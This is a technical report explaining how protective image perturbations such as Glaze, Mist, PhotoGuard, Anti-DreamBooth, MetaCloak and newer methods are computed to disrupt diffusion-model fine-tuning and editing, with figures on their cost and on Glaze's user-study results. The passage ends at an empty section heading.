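# Invisible image perturbations against generative AI: how they work, how well they protect, and how models resist them

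## How image generators learn, and what a perturbation is

A protective perturbation is a small, computed change to an image, meant to disrupt generative models without being visible to people. Artists add them to their pictures before posting, so that nobody can train an image generator to imitate their style. Other people can add them to photographs of themselves to prevent fakes. The best-known tools date from 2023, and Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* that they have been downloaded more than a million times. Researchers disagree about whether the tools work.

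In this report, the publisher is anyone who perturbs images before putting them online, such as an artist, a photographer or someone sharing a holiday album. The copier is anyone who trains, fine-tunes or prompts a model with those images against the publisher's wishes. What the publisher can hope to disrupt depends on how the copier's model works.

### The latent diffusion model

The tools mostly target one kind of generator, the latent diffusion model, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Stable Diffusion, a family of generators that anyone can download, belongs to this kind. Training goes like this:

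1. An encoder E compresses the image X into a smaller array of numbers, the latent z = E(X).
2. The training program draws random noise ε from a normal distribution and mixes it with the latent: z_τ = α_τ z + σ_τ ε. The time step τ fixes the two mixing weights α_τ and σ_τ, which run from almost pure picture to almost pure noise.
3. A second network, the denoiser, receives the noisy latent, the time step and a text caption, and predicts the noise.
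4. The program compares the prediction with the real noise and adjusts the denoiser to shrink the difference.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 compresses a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, which consists of 786,432 numbers, into a latent of 16,384 numbers, a forty-eighth as many. Rombach and colleagues used compression because most of the data in a digital image describes detail that people barely perceive, and a model that works on the latent does not have to use computing time on that detail.

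In the notation of Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, the quantity to shrink, called the loss, is

‖ε_θ(z_τ, τ, c) − ε‖²

Here ε is the noise that the program added, and ε_θ(z_τ, τ, c) is the denoiser's prediction of it from the noisy latent z_τ, the time step τ and the caption c, which a text encoder has turned into numbers. The subscript θ stands for the denoiser's adjustable parameters. The double bars and the square denote the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the prediction and those of the real noise, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Training lowers the average of this loss over many images, time steps and draws of noise.

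Predicting noise teaches a network to generate images because the denoiser can separate noise from picture only if its parameters capture what pictures with a given caption usually look like. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, guided by the user's prompt. A decoder then turns the resulting latent into pixels.

Two networks therefore process a publisher's picture when a copier trains a model on it. A perturbation can act on the encoder, as in Glaze and Mist, or on the denoiser, as in Anti-DreamBooth.

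### What a publisher may want to block

Most research deals with fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a few images so that it reproduces their subject or style. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned a whole model on three to five photographs captioned with a rare, meaningless word, so that using the word in a prompt then produced that particular dog or backpack. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) proposed textual inversion, which leaves the model unchanged and searches only for a new "word", a vector in the text encoder, that makes the model reproduce the example images. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) froze the original weights of a language model and trained only small matrices added to its layers. Users of image generators have since adopted this shortcut.

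All these methods lower essentially the same loss as the original training, but on the publisher's pictures. DreamBooth adds a term to preserve the model's ability to draw other dogs. The methods differ in which numbers they change: all of θ, one word vector, or a few small matrices. None of them requires a laboratory. Ruiz and colleagues needed about five minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, and *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reported an average of 18 minutes on a consumer graphics card, with as few as 20 works by the artist.

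In style mimicry, the copier fine-tunes a model on an artist's work to generate new images in that artist's style. Shan and colleagues describe the first well-known case, in which a Reddit user made a model of the American artist Hollie Mengert's style and gave it away online. Their tool, Glaze (2023), alters artworks so that a model fine-tuned on them learns a different style. Mist (2023) is also meant to prevent style mimicry. Anti-DreamBooth (2023) is meant to protect people in photographs by stopping a fine-tuned model from producing fake pictures of them.

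A copier can also edit a single image without any training. The simplest method adds noise to the photograph and then uses the denoiser to remove it, with a new prompt if the copier wants something changed. Gal and colleagues note that this tends to alter the content considerably. Later methods keep more of the original. Because the model's parameters don't change, the perturbation has to take effect while the model processes that one image. PhotoGuard (2023) is a tool against malicious edits of this kind.

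The base model itself is trained on images and captions that companies and research groups collect from the web. LAION, the collection that Shan and colleagues cite, holds 5 billion images from 3 billion web pages, and its compilers did not filter out copyrighted work. This training alone can be enough to imitate a well-known artist. The prompt "a painting in the style of Greg Rutkowski" produced passable imitations without fine-tuning because the training data contained many of the Polish artist's pictures under his name. A publisher with a thousand images contributes only one in five million to such a collection, so protecting them is a different problem from protecting a portfolio. Nightshade (2023), from the same University of Chicago group as Glaze, therefore relies on poisoning, in which publishers place altered images in the training data so that the finished model connects a word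 in a prompt with the wrong subject.

### Why a tiny change can mislead a network

The underlying discovery dates from 2013, before these generators existed. Researchers found that they could make an image classifier, a network that names what a picture shows, give a wrong answer by changing the picture so slightly that it looked the same. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels a picture of a panda correctly but labels a seemingly identical copy as something else.

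*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how many small changes to an image can add up to a large change in a network's output. The simplest possible network multiplies each of n colour values by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose we raise every value that has a positive weight by a small amount, and lower every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds almost nothing to the sum, but together they raise it by the size of each change, times the average size of a weight, times n.

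For images, n is large. If an image has 786,432 colour values on a scale from 0 to 1 and each changes by 0.047, the sum moves by about 37,000 times the average weight. Random noise of the same strength moves it far less, because its pushes up and down mostly cancel. If all the weights were equally large, the typical shift would be about 42 times the weight, nearly 900 times smaller. A publisher therefore cannot just add random grain to a picture, because a perturbation gets its strength from computing which way to push each value.

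For real networks, which compute more than a single sum, Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient, a list of how fast the network's error rises as each colour value rises. They moved every value by the same small step, up or down, in the direction that increases the error. A step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, gave to a picture.

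Their explanation is disputed. It assumes that a network behaves almost linearly, like a simple sum, near a given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found the network markedly less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) still reported no consensus on the cause. The dispute matters little to a publisher, because the method works whether or not the explanation is right. The tool computes the gradient, takes a small step, and usually repeats this many times.

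Protective perturbations apply the recipe to a generator, where they aim to disturb a latent or a noise prediction instead of a label. Rombach and colleagues designed the encoder's compression to drop imperceptible detail, but an imperceptible perturbation can still get through because the tool computes it using the encoder itself, and so finds the directions the encoder responds to.

The tool computes the perturbation using a surrogate model, which may differ from the copier's model. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the same adversarial example often misleads classifiers with different architectures or different training data. Publishers depend on a similar transfer from the surrogate to models they have never seen, but this transfer is not guaranteed.

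### The budget, and what "imperceptible" means

Without a limit, the computation would ruin the picture, so the tool works within a budget η, the largest change it may make to any colour value of any pixel. If δ is the perturbation, the rule is ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ η, where ‖δ‖_∞ is the largest entry of δ, ignoring sign. An ordinary digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Park and colleagues compared ten methods at η = 12/255, so no value could move by more than 12 steps, or about 5% of its range. A medium grey of 128, for example, could end up anywhere between 116 and 140. The budget does not limit how many values change, so a tool may move all of them by the full 12 steps.

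Researchers therefore also report how much the image has changed overall. The older measure is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. To calculate it, they square the difference between the original and altered image for every colour value, take the average, and compute 10 · log₁₀(255² / average) in decibels. A higher PSNR means a smaller difference. If every value changed by 12 steps, the PSNR would be 26.5 decibels. On photographs of faces, Park and colleagues measured between 33.6 and 35.6 decibels, a typical change of four to five steps.

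PSNR treats all differences of the same size alike, wherever they fall in the picture. LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, is meant to match human perception more closely. It passes both images through a network already trained to process pictures, compares the activations, and weights the differences according to a large set of human judgements about which images look alike. On its usual scale, 0 means identical and 1 means completely dissimilar. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) found that such activations agreed with human judgements far better than PSNR did.

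Images with similar PSNR can have very different LPIPS. In tests by Park and colleagues, PhotoGuard's perturbations at the same budget had almost the same PSNR on faces and artworks (34.6 and 34.3 decibels), but LPIPS was 0.226 on the faces and 0.115 on the artworks. Presumably the pattern is harder to see in brushwork than on smooth skin, though the experiment does not establish the reason.

None of these numbers shows that people don't notice a perturbation. When a paper in this field calls a change "imperceptible", the word usually means that the change stays within a limit the researchers set in the computation. Park and colleagues measure what they call imperceptibility with PSNR and LPIPS, without asking viewers. Shan and colleagues call Glaze's perturbations "imperceptible" in one place and "barely perceptible" in another.

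LPIPS is based on human judgements, but of other images. In *Bridging the Gap Between Computational Photography and Visual Recognition* (2019), LPIPS scores between 0 and 0.1 coincided with ratings close to "no change" for some image-enhancement methods. The face scores of Park and colleagues start at 0.17. The comparison is loose, because the 2019 raters were judging whether an image had improved, but it hardly supports calling a budget of 12/255 invisible by definition. Only tests with viewers can show whether people notice changes of that size.

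### The order of play

The publisher chooses a tool and a strength, posts the picture, and then has no control over the copies other people save. The copier acts later, without time pressure, and may know exactly which tools exist. They choose the model and the fine-tuning script, and they can first process the images to weaken the perturbation, a step called purification.

Every experiment on these tools has to assume what the artist and the copier each know and control, and much of the disagreement in the field comes from differences in these assumptions. Shan and colleagues first assumed that both use the same encoder, reasoning that most copiers use Stable Diffusion, and later relaxed the assumption. Hönig and colleagues gave the copier full control over the downloaded images and the training. But they also favoured the artist by assuming that every picture the artist has online carries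 a perturbation, which is seldom true of artists who have been posting work for years.

Hönig and colleagues, who had tested Glaze version 1.1.1, told the makers of the tools about their results before publication. The Glaze team responded with version 2.1, designed to withstand the methods used in the tests. Artists can protect new pictures with version 2.1, but if someone has already saved a picture protected with version 1.1.1, that copy keeps the old perturbation.

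## How protective perturbations are computed

Most protection tools compute their perturbations with projected gradient descent. They differ mainly in which quantity they maximize or minimize.

### Projected gradient descent

The developers of a tool first choose a surrogate model, almost always a version of Stable Diffusion. They then choose an objective, a formula that uses the surrogate to turn a picture into a single number L. For example, L might be the denoiser's error on the picture. To raise L, the program does the following:

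1. It starts from the original picture X, sometimes with a little random noise added.
2. It runs the picture through the surrogate and calculates L.
3. It computes the gradient of L with respect to the colour values.
4. It moves every colour value by a small fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
5. It clips the result. Any value that has moved further than the budget η from its original goes back to the limit, and no value may leave the range from 0 to 255.
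6. It repeats steps 2 to 5, from about 40 times to a few hundred.

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, write one round as

X_k = Π(X_{k−1} + α · sgn(∇L))

where ∇L is the gradient, sgn keeps only its signs, and Π stands for the clipping. If the aim is to lower L, the plus becomes a minus.

With α = 1 and η = 12, a colour value of 128 reaches 140 after twelve rounds if its gradient stays positive. In every later round, the program raises it to 141 and clips it back to 140. If the gradient turns negative, the program lowers the value again. A run of 100 rounds is enough to move a value across its whole permitted range about four times, so the program can undo changes that helped at first but stopped helping once the other values had changed, which it couldn't do with a single large step.

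Keeping only the signs means a colour value with a weak influence on L moves as far as one with a strong influence. This suits the budget, which limits each value separately, so changing one value by the maximum amount doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

Programs compute the gradient by backpropagation, which works backwards from L through each layer of the surrogate and requires that layer's intermediate results to be in memory. A perturbation therefore takes more memory and computation when more of the surrogate lies between the picture and L. An objective that involves only the encoder takes little of either. One that involves the denoiser takes more, and one that involves the whole image-generation process, with its dozens of denoising steps, can exceed the memory of a data-centre graphics processor.

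### Moving the compressed image: PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, introduced PhotoGuard with an objective of the cheap kind. The program lowers

‖E(X + δ) − z_target‖²

where E is the encoder, δ is the perturbation and z_target is the latent of some other picture, such as a plain grey one. The perturbed photograph still looks like the photograph, but the encoder turns it into something close to the latent of a grey image. Everything after the encoder works from that latent, so an edit starts from the wrong picture.

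This objective does not address the user's prompt, which enters the model separately. Salman and colleagues perturbed a photograph of two men watching tennis and gave the model the prompt "two men in a wedding". The model still drew two men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws.

They therefore tried a second objective, ‖f(X + δ) − X_target‖², where f is the complete editing process, including the prompt, and X_target is the output they wanted. With this objective, the wedding suits disappeared. But backpropagating through the full process required more than the 40 gigabytes of memory on their processor, so they backpropagated through only a few denoising steps. *MIRAGE* (2026) gives this memory requirement as the reason that work on protection against editing has concentrated on latent diffusion models, whose encoder can be treated separately.

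An encoder objective does not need a target. According to *DCT-Shield* (2025), the tool EditShield maximises the distance between the latents of the original and perturbed images.

Mist combines an encoder objective with the denoiser's error. In its default mode, which Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, call fused, the program raises

w · ‖ε_θ(z_τ, τ, c) − ε‖² − ‖E(Y) − E(X + δ)‖

The first term is the model's own training loss, calculated on the perturbed picture. The second is the distance between the latents of the perturbed picture and those of a target picture Y, and the minus sign means that the program reduces this distance. The default weight w is 10,000, and the experiments used a budget of 17/255.

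Liang and Wu used both the encoder and denoiser terms because copiers use different methods. Textual inversion leaves the denoiser unchanged, so a perturbation computed against the denoiser is still applied to the same network. DreamBooth changes the denoiser during fine-tuning but normally leaves the encoder alone, so the encoder term should remain more effective against it. Their tests supported this, although the results didn't change steadily with w, and they suspected that the two terms partly interfere with each other. When Park and colleagues reran Mist with the same target picture as PhotoGuard, the two tools gave almost the same results, which suggests that the encoder term produces most of Mist's effect.

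The choice of Y matters a great deal. Liang and Wu compared a black image, a photograph of a sculpture, a photograph of a building and a dense pattern of repeated "MIST" logos. The black image worked worst. High contrast made the effect stronger, and repetition seemed to help it survive when the copier cropped and resized the picture. Liang and Wu admit that four pictures are too few to establish a rule, but later tools have adopted the logo pattern.

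Glaze also moves the latent towards a target, but uses a different target for each artwork. Shan and colleagues argue that a fixed target, such as a grey image, wastes most of the perturbation budget, because an artist only needs to shift the style. An image generator's encoder has to preserve everything needed to redraw the picture, including objects, positions and colours. Shifting all of that by a useful amount takes a larger perturbation than misleading a face-recognition network, whose features mostly concern identity.

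Nobody can define style as a set of entries in a latent, so Shan and colleagues avoid having to. Glaze first picks a target style T. It calculates the average latent of the artist's work and of each candidate style, keeps the candidates whose distance from the artist lies between the 50th and the 75th percentile, and chooses one of them at random. Stable Diffusion then redraws the artwork X in that style, for example as an oil painting by Van Gogh, with the same subject in the same place. Shan and colleagues write Ω(X, T) for the redrawn version, and Glaze lowers

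‖E(Ω(X, T)) − E(X + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS − p, 0)

(Here α is a weight, no longer a step length.) The two pictures share their content, so their latents differ mostly in style, and the perturbation concentrates on that difference.

The second term replaces the budget η with a limit p on the LPIPS between the original and the perturbed artwork, set to 0.05 in the main experiments. The term is zero up to the limit and then grows with the LPIPS. The limit is therefore soft, and the program can exceed p slightly if this improves the first term enough. The second term also sets no maximum change for any single colour value, so Glaze can change a few values strongly where this barely raises the LPIPS.

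Glaze runs 500 steps of Adam, also without signed steps or clipping. Adam is a standard optimiser that adapts the step for each value based on that value's gradients so far.

### Raising the prediction error: AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth

*Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) targets only the denoiser. Its method, AdvDM, perturbs the image to increase the denoiser's training loss, ‖ε_θ(z_τ, τ, c) − ε‖².

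The ideal would be to find a picture X to which the diffusion model assigns a very low probability, p(X). Nobody can compute p(X), so AdvDM instead raises the training loss, which is an upper bound on −log p(X), a quantity that grows as p(X) falls. Raising the bound does not guarantee that −log p(X) rises too. The derivation gives a reason to raise the loss, but only experiments can show whether doing so protects anyone.

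Averaging the loss over all time steps and all possible draws of noise is infeasible, so in each round AdvDM draws one time step and one noise sample, computes the gradient for that draw and takes a signed step. A single gradient is a poor estimate of the average gradient, but over the 40 rounds that Liang and colleagues used, changes that help for most draws accumulate while those that help for only one tend to cancel.

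AdvDM treats the model as fixed, which is accurate for textual inversion. A copier who uses DreamBooth changes the model, and does so using the perturbed pictures themselves. Le and colleagues wrote this down as two nested problems:

- The copier chooses the parameters θ* that minimise the fine-tuning loss on the perturbed photographs X + δ.
- The publisher chooses δ, within the budget, so that a model with the parameters θ* has the largest possible error on the clean photographs X.

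Solving this exactly would mean rerunning the copier's whole fine-tuning after every small change to δ. Le and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The simpler one fine-tunes a surrogate once on clean photographs of the person and then raises that model's error by projected gradient descent. The other, which became the standard version of Anti-DreamBooth, alternates between simulating the copier and improving the perturbation:

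1. The program makes a copy of the surrogate and briefly fine-tunes the copy on a few clean photographs of the person.
2. It uses this copy to update the perturbations by projected gradient descent, raising the copy's error on the perturbed photographs.
3. It fine-tunes the original surrogate on the newly perturbed photographs, as a copier would, and returns to the first step.

Over successive rounds, the surrogate comes to resemble the model a copier would end up with. Le and colleagues needed five minutes for this on an A100, a data-centre processor, compared with two for the simpler shortcut. The method also requires a guess about the copier's settings. Their default simulation uses the caption "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is the meaningless word from the common DreamBooth script, but a copier can choose another.

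The copier may also use a different base model, so Le and colleagues tried three versions of Stable Diffusion as surrogates, using them in turn because the three would not fit in memory together.

### Computing through random transformations: MetaCloak

A perturbation consists of exact changes to exact pixels, and ordinary handling of an image disturbs them. A website may compress an upload, and a copier may crop or blur it before training. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *MetaCloak*, built such changes into the computation. Before calculating the loss, their program applies a transformation g, drawn at random from a set that the copier might use. The simulated copier then minimises

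the average of L_ft(g(X + δ); θ) over the photographs and the transformations

where L_ft is the fine-tuning loss. The gradient passes back through g to the pixels. If part of the perturbation works only on the untouched file, it helps in some rounds and not in others, and the signed steps soon replace it. A part that works with or without blur receives a push in the same direction nearly every time. In effect, the program spends the budget on patterns that survive the transformations in the set. It has no reason to find patterns that survive anything else.

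Liu and colleagues also changed how Anti-DreamBooth simulates the copier. They objected to its fine-tuning on clean photographs, since a real copier has only perturbed ones. MetaCloak trains its surrogate only on perturbed photographs and looks ahead to later training steps. In each round it copies the surrogate, trains the copy for K steps on the current perturbed photographs, measures how badly the copy then performs, and uses the result to adjust the pixels. The surrogate itself then trains for a few steps on the adjusted photographs before the next round. Looking ahead through a whole fine-tuning run would be more accurate, but a run has about a thousand steps, and most machines could not hold the intermediate results in memory.

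A perturbation computed on a single surrogate can come to depend on that model's training history. MetaCloak, by Liu and colleagues, therefore uses a pool of surrogates at different stages of fine-tuning and looks for perturbations that make all of them learn badly. The technique comes from meta-learning, which normally looks for settings that let a model learn well on many tasks. Preparing the pool is a large part of why MetaCloak is the slowest method in this section.

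### One common error for every image: ACE and the TRP loss

AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth raise the denoiser's error in whatever direction is easiest for each picture. Someone copying the pictures usually trains a model on several at once, and errors that point in different directions may cancel during training. To avoid this, Le and colleagues tried versions of Anti-DreamBooth with a single target for all photographs. These versions barely worked, and for a while targets seemed ineffective for this kind of objective.

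Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023), in *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, had more success with a carefully chosen target. Their method, ACE, lowers

‖ε_θ(z_τ, τ, c) − T‖²

where T is now the latent of a target picture, the same for every image. ACE perturbs the picture so that the denoiser predicts something resembling T instead of the noise. Zheng and colleagues looked for a T that people find unpleasant to look at, and drew on research into visual discomfort, which names high-contrast stripes, moiré patterns and overcrowded designs. Mist's logo pattern has all of these features, so they took it over and adjusted its contrast and the number of repetitions. ACE also alternates with simulated fine-tuning, as Anti-DreamBooth does. A variant, ACE+, adds Mist's encoder term with the same target.

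In their explanation, a shared target helps because the perturbations then give all the images the same error pattern. During fine-tuning, the model learns a correction that cancels this pattern, because that lowers its loss on every image in the set. The model then applies the correction to everything it generates, where there is no error to cancel, so the reverse of the pattern appears in the output.

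To test this explanation, Zheng and colleagues compared the original model's error on perturbed pictures with the fine-tuned model's error on clean ones. If the explanation is right, the two errors should point in opposite directions. The cosine similarity between them was −0.30, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. This moderate negative value supports the explanation but does not show that the learned correction is the main cause of the damage. Zheng and colleagues themselves call the explanation a hypothesis.

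Park and colleagues took this explanation as the starting point for their own objective, the target residual projection (TRP) loss. They work with the residual r = ε_θ(z_τ, τ, c) − ε, the predicted noise minus the real noise. The training loss is ‖r‖². When a copier fine-tunes, the gradient that changes the model's parameters is

∇_θ ‖r‖² = 2 Jᵀ r

where J is a table of how fast each entry of the prediction changes with each parameter. J depends on whether the copier adjusts the whole model or a few small LoRA matrices. At the start of fine-tuning r is the same in both cases, so an objective that controls r does not have to guess the copier's method.

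Let r_p be the residual of the protected picture, and r_t that of a target picture, which Park and colleagues calculate once and average over 100 combinations of time step and noise. An obvious way to give all pictures a common error is to make r_p resemble r_t by lowering the squared distance between them. Multiplied out, this distance is

‖r_p − r_t‖² = ‖r_p‖² − 2⟨r_p, r_t⟩ + ‖r_t‖²

where ⟨r_p, r_t⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, which is large when the two residuals are long and point the same way. The last term is constant. The middle one rewards agreement with the target, as intended. The first term is the trouble, because ‖r_p‖² is the copier's own training loss, and a program that lowers the whole expression has a reason to lower this as well.

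For example, in two dimensions, suppose r_p = (4, 0) and r_t = (1, 2). The copier's loss is 4² + 0² = 16.

The fastest way to bring r_p closer to r_t is to move it along the difference r_t − r_p = (−3, 2), which has length √13 ≈ 3.61. A step of length 0.5 in that direction is (−0.42, 0.28), which moves r_p to (3.58, 0.28). This lowers the copier's loss to about 12.9, leaving less for the copier to reduce.

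A step of the same length along r_t itself is (0.22, 0.45), since r_t has length √5 ≈ 2.24. This step moves r_p to (4.22, 0.45) and raises the copier's loss to about 18.0.

The second step is also much better at producing the common error. The component of r_p along the target direction is ⟨r_p, r_t⟩/‖r_t‖, which starts at 4/2.24 ≈ 1.79. The first step raises it only to 1.85, because most of that step shrinks r_p. The second step raises it by the full 0.5, to 2.29.

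The TRP loss keeps only this quantity. The program lowers

−⟨r_p, r_t⟩ / ‖r_t‖

within the budget η, using ordinary projected gradient descent. Dividing by ‖r_t‖ means that only the direction of the target residual counts.

A real program can change r_p only indirectly, by changing pixels, and the resulting residual depends on the surrogate. But Park and colleagues measured the same effect on real faces. The average length of the residual was 40.5 for clean pictures. At a budget of 12/255, matching r_t exactly reduced it to 33.2, and the TRP loss increased it to 52.1. A shorter residual does not have to mean weaker protection, since some perturbations are designed to lower the training error so that the model has little left to learn from a picture. In this experiment, though, it did mean weaker protection, and at budgets up to 8/255, exact matching left faces slightly less protected than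 no perturbation at all.

They also tested whether the protection comes from the target residual or the projection. With ACE's target in place of r_t, the projection made the residual almost as long (51.4), but the protection was about the same as ACE's. Raising the error in no particular direction, as AdvDM does, gave the longest residual (57.4) but weak protection. A large error is therefore not enough for strong protection, and not every fixed direction works. These comparisons fit the explanation of Zheng and colleagues, but they cover only ten people and ten artists, and the copier's base model was the surrogate itself. The choice of target picture mattered a lot for Mist and ACE, but Park and colleagues used the same one throughout, so it is still unclear how much their result depends on it.

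### Generators that protect any image

All the methods described so far run a new optimisation for each picture. A few groups have instead trained a network that takes a picture and produces a perturbation for it. The developers do the optimisation once, during training, and the publisher only runs the finished network.

Park and colleagues describe two earlier examples, RID and FastProtect. RID is a network trained against several surrogate models to produce a perturbation in a single pass. FastProtect holds a set of finished perturbations and selects among them based on the image's latent. Park and colleagues argue that one pass gives a network too little opportunity to refine its output, whereas projected gradient descent improves a perturbation over a hundred rounds.

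The protective diffusion model (PDM) is a small diffusion model that generates perturbations instead of images. It starts from random noise the size of the image and removes noise in 50 steps until a perturbation remains. At each step, the network also receives the clean image and the target residual r_t. PDM has 36 million parameters, and a publisher can run it without Stable Diffusion.

Park and colleagues trained it in two stages. The first is distillation, in which a network learns to imitate a slower method. They ran projected gradient descent with the TRP loss on 5,000 photographs of faces and 5,000 artworks, and stored each perturbation δ* with its picture. They varied the number of rounds from 50 to 250 and the step size from 0.5 to 2 colour steps, because fixed settings would have given nearly every picture a single target perturbation, and a diffusion model needs a range of targets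 to learn from. They also rounded the stored perturbations to whole colour steps, because the values are rounded this way when a picture is saved as an image file for publication.

Training works as it does for any diffusion model. The program mixes δ* with noise ε to get δ_s = α_s δ* + σ_s ε, and the network learns to predict v_s = α_s ε − σ_s δ*. Simple arithmetic on δ_s and v_s then recovers the perturbation.

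After this stage, PDM's perturbations have the right structure but protect noticeably less well than those of the method it imitates. PDM has so far been trained to imitate good perturbations, without any feedback on whether its own work.

The second stage, reward training, supplies this signal. PDM generates a perturbation for a picture in the usual 50 steps. Backpropagating through all 50 would need too much memory, so the program picks two at random, excluding the first 30%, where the output is still mostly noise. At each chosen step, it estimates the finished perturbation, clips it to the budget, adds it to the picture and calculates the TRP loss with Stable Diffusion 1.5. It then uses backpropagation to calculate how to change PDM's parameters to reduce the loss.

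Before calculating the loss, the program randomly chooses whether to compress the picture as a JPEG, resize it, add noise to it or leave it unchanged. MetaCloak uses the same idea, but on the publisher's computer rather than the developers'. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so small changes to the picture don't affect the rounded values, and the gradient is useless. The program therefore compresses the picture in the forward pass but calculates the gradient in the backward pass as if compression had changed nothing.

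Both stages were necessary. When Park and colleagues left out distillation, reward training from a random start was unstable, and when they left out the reward, PDM performed worse than the teacher it imitated. A version that produced the perturbation in one pass also did worse, which supports their argument for many small steps. A single precomputed perturbation added to every picture did worse still.

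### What a perturbation costs

Park and colleagues timed the methods on 512 by 512 pixel pictures, using one RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card. The times below include preparing a surrogate, which several methods must do for each new person or artist before they can start on the first picture.

| Method | Seconds for one picture | Of which preparation | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RID | 0.26 | – | 2.1 |
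| PDM | 1.04 | – | 2.8 |
| PhotoGuard (encoder objective) | 4.27 | – | 4.9 |
| TRP loss with projected gradient descent | 10.4 | – | 5.1 |
| AdvDM | 11.1 | – | 5.1 |
| Mist | 11.3 | – | 5.1 |
| ACE | 33.6 | 15.7 | 7.1 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 92.4 | 60.6 | 14.6 |
| MetaCloak | 1,667 | 1,082 | 16.5 |

Running time depends on the objective. PhotoGuard backpropagates only through the encoder. AdvDM, Mist and the TRP loss add one pass through the denoiser in each round, which more than doubles the time for the same 100 rounds. ACE, Anti-DreamBooth and MetaCloak also train models while computing the perturbation.

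Preparation takes up 1,082 of MetaCloak's 1,667 seconds and is needed only once per person. Each further photograph takes about 585 seconds. If the time per photograph stays constant, protecting an album of 100 photographs of one person takes under two minutes with PDM, about seven minutes with PhotoGuard, 54 minutes with Anti-DreamBooth and more than 16 hours with MetaCloak.

PDM's one second per picture doesn't include training, which took Park and colleagues about 34 hours on the same type of card, half of it to make the 10,000 example perturbations. PDM saves a little over nine seconds per picture compared with running the TRP loss directly, so it takes roughly 13,000 pictures to make up the training time. Few artists have that many, but PDM does save time for a publisher who downloads a trained generator, or for a website that protects every upload. Park and colleagues say they will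 release their trained generator.

Most publishers do not own such a card either. Shan and colleagues designed Glaze for artists with ordinary laptops. They measured an average of 1.2 minutes per artwork on an older high-end graphics card and 7.3 minutes on a processor alone. Their test images were up to 6,000 pixels in size, so these times can't be compared with those in the table. At 7.3 minutes each, an artist would need about 24 hours to protect 200 pictures.

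## Laboratory tests of protected images used as published

Many copiers will not know or care that a picture carries a perturbation, and will use it just as they downloaded it. Protection is most likely to work in this case, so a tool that fails here is unlikely to stop a determined copier. Laboratory results for such unaltered images range from almost complete protection to none, and much of the difference comes from the copier's model and training script.

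### Glaze's own evaluation

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze in 2023 on pictures by 199 artists. Four were working professionals who each supplied 26 to 34 pieces that were not in the public training sets. The other 195 were historical artists, each represented by 30 randomly chosen works from WikiArt, an online collection of paintings. The researchers protected the pictures and fine-tuned a generator on 80% of each artist's work. Then they prompted it with captions of the remaining pictures, each ending in the artist's name, such as "mountain range by Vincent van Gogh".

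The researchers considered artists the only reliable judges of an imitation, so they recruited 1,156 people through artists' professional networks, 151 of whom also took a longer follow-up survey. For 13 of the imitated artists, judges saw four imitations beside four originals and rated how well the protection had worked on a five-point scale. The published success rate is the share of ratings in the top two categories.

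With Stable Diffusion as the generator, the protection succeeded in 94.3% of ratings for the current artists and 93.3% for the historical ones. Without Glaze, the figures were 4.6% and 4.2%, so the judges were distinguishing protected from unprotected cases. Hönig and colleagues summarise the result as mimicry succeeding in 6% of protected cases, but that 6% is the remainder after subtracting the successes and includes judges who chose the middle of the scale. The judges also counted the protection as successful when an imitation was only of poor quality, as Shan and colleagues note when discussing noisy images. A high rating therefore means that the imitation was unusable, but not necessarily that the style had disappeared from it.

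Three further tests were harder for Glaze, although the copier did not clean the images. When the artist's tool and the copier's model used different encoders, Glaze's success rate stayed above 90%. It was about 92% on scenario.gg, a commercial service that trained imitation models on uploaded pictures and did not disclose its method. In the third test, the copier generated 100 pictures from the same prompt and looked for a successful imitation among them. An automatic classifier found at least one picture in the artist's genre in only 4.3% of cases, and over 94% of judges still considered those pictures failed imitations.

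### Protecting only some of the pictures

Artists who have posted work for years can protect only part of it, so Shan and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of protected and unprotected pictures. When only a quarter of the pictures were protected, judges still rated the protection successful in 87.2% of cases. The imitations came closer to the artist's real style as the unprotected share grew.

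The 87.2% figure is for a copier who trains on the whole mixture. But fine-tuning needs only about 20 pictures, so if an artist protects 25 of 100 pictures online, a copier can use the dates to find the other 75 and train on those. Pictures posted before Glaze came out in March 2023 cannot contain its perturbations unless the artist replaced them. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that a copier can imitate established artists from their older work alone.

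Protecting new work can help an artist whose style is still changing, or one whose copier downloads everything without checking it, but it does little for an artist with a large archive in the same style. Over 40% of the surveyed artists with pictures online expected to increase that number by more than a quarter within a year. More than 81% said their style had changed over their career, and half of these were less concerned about theft of their old style.

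### The same pictures with another script

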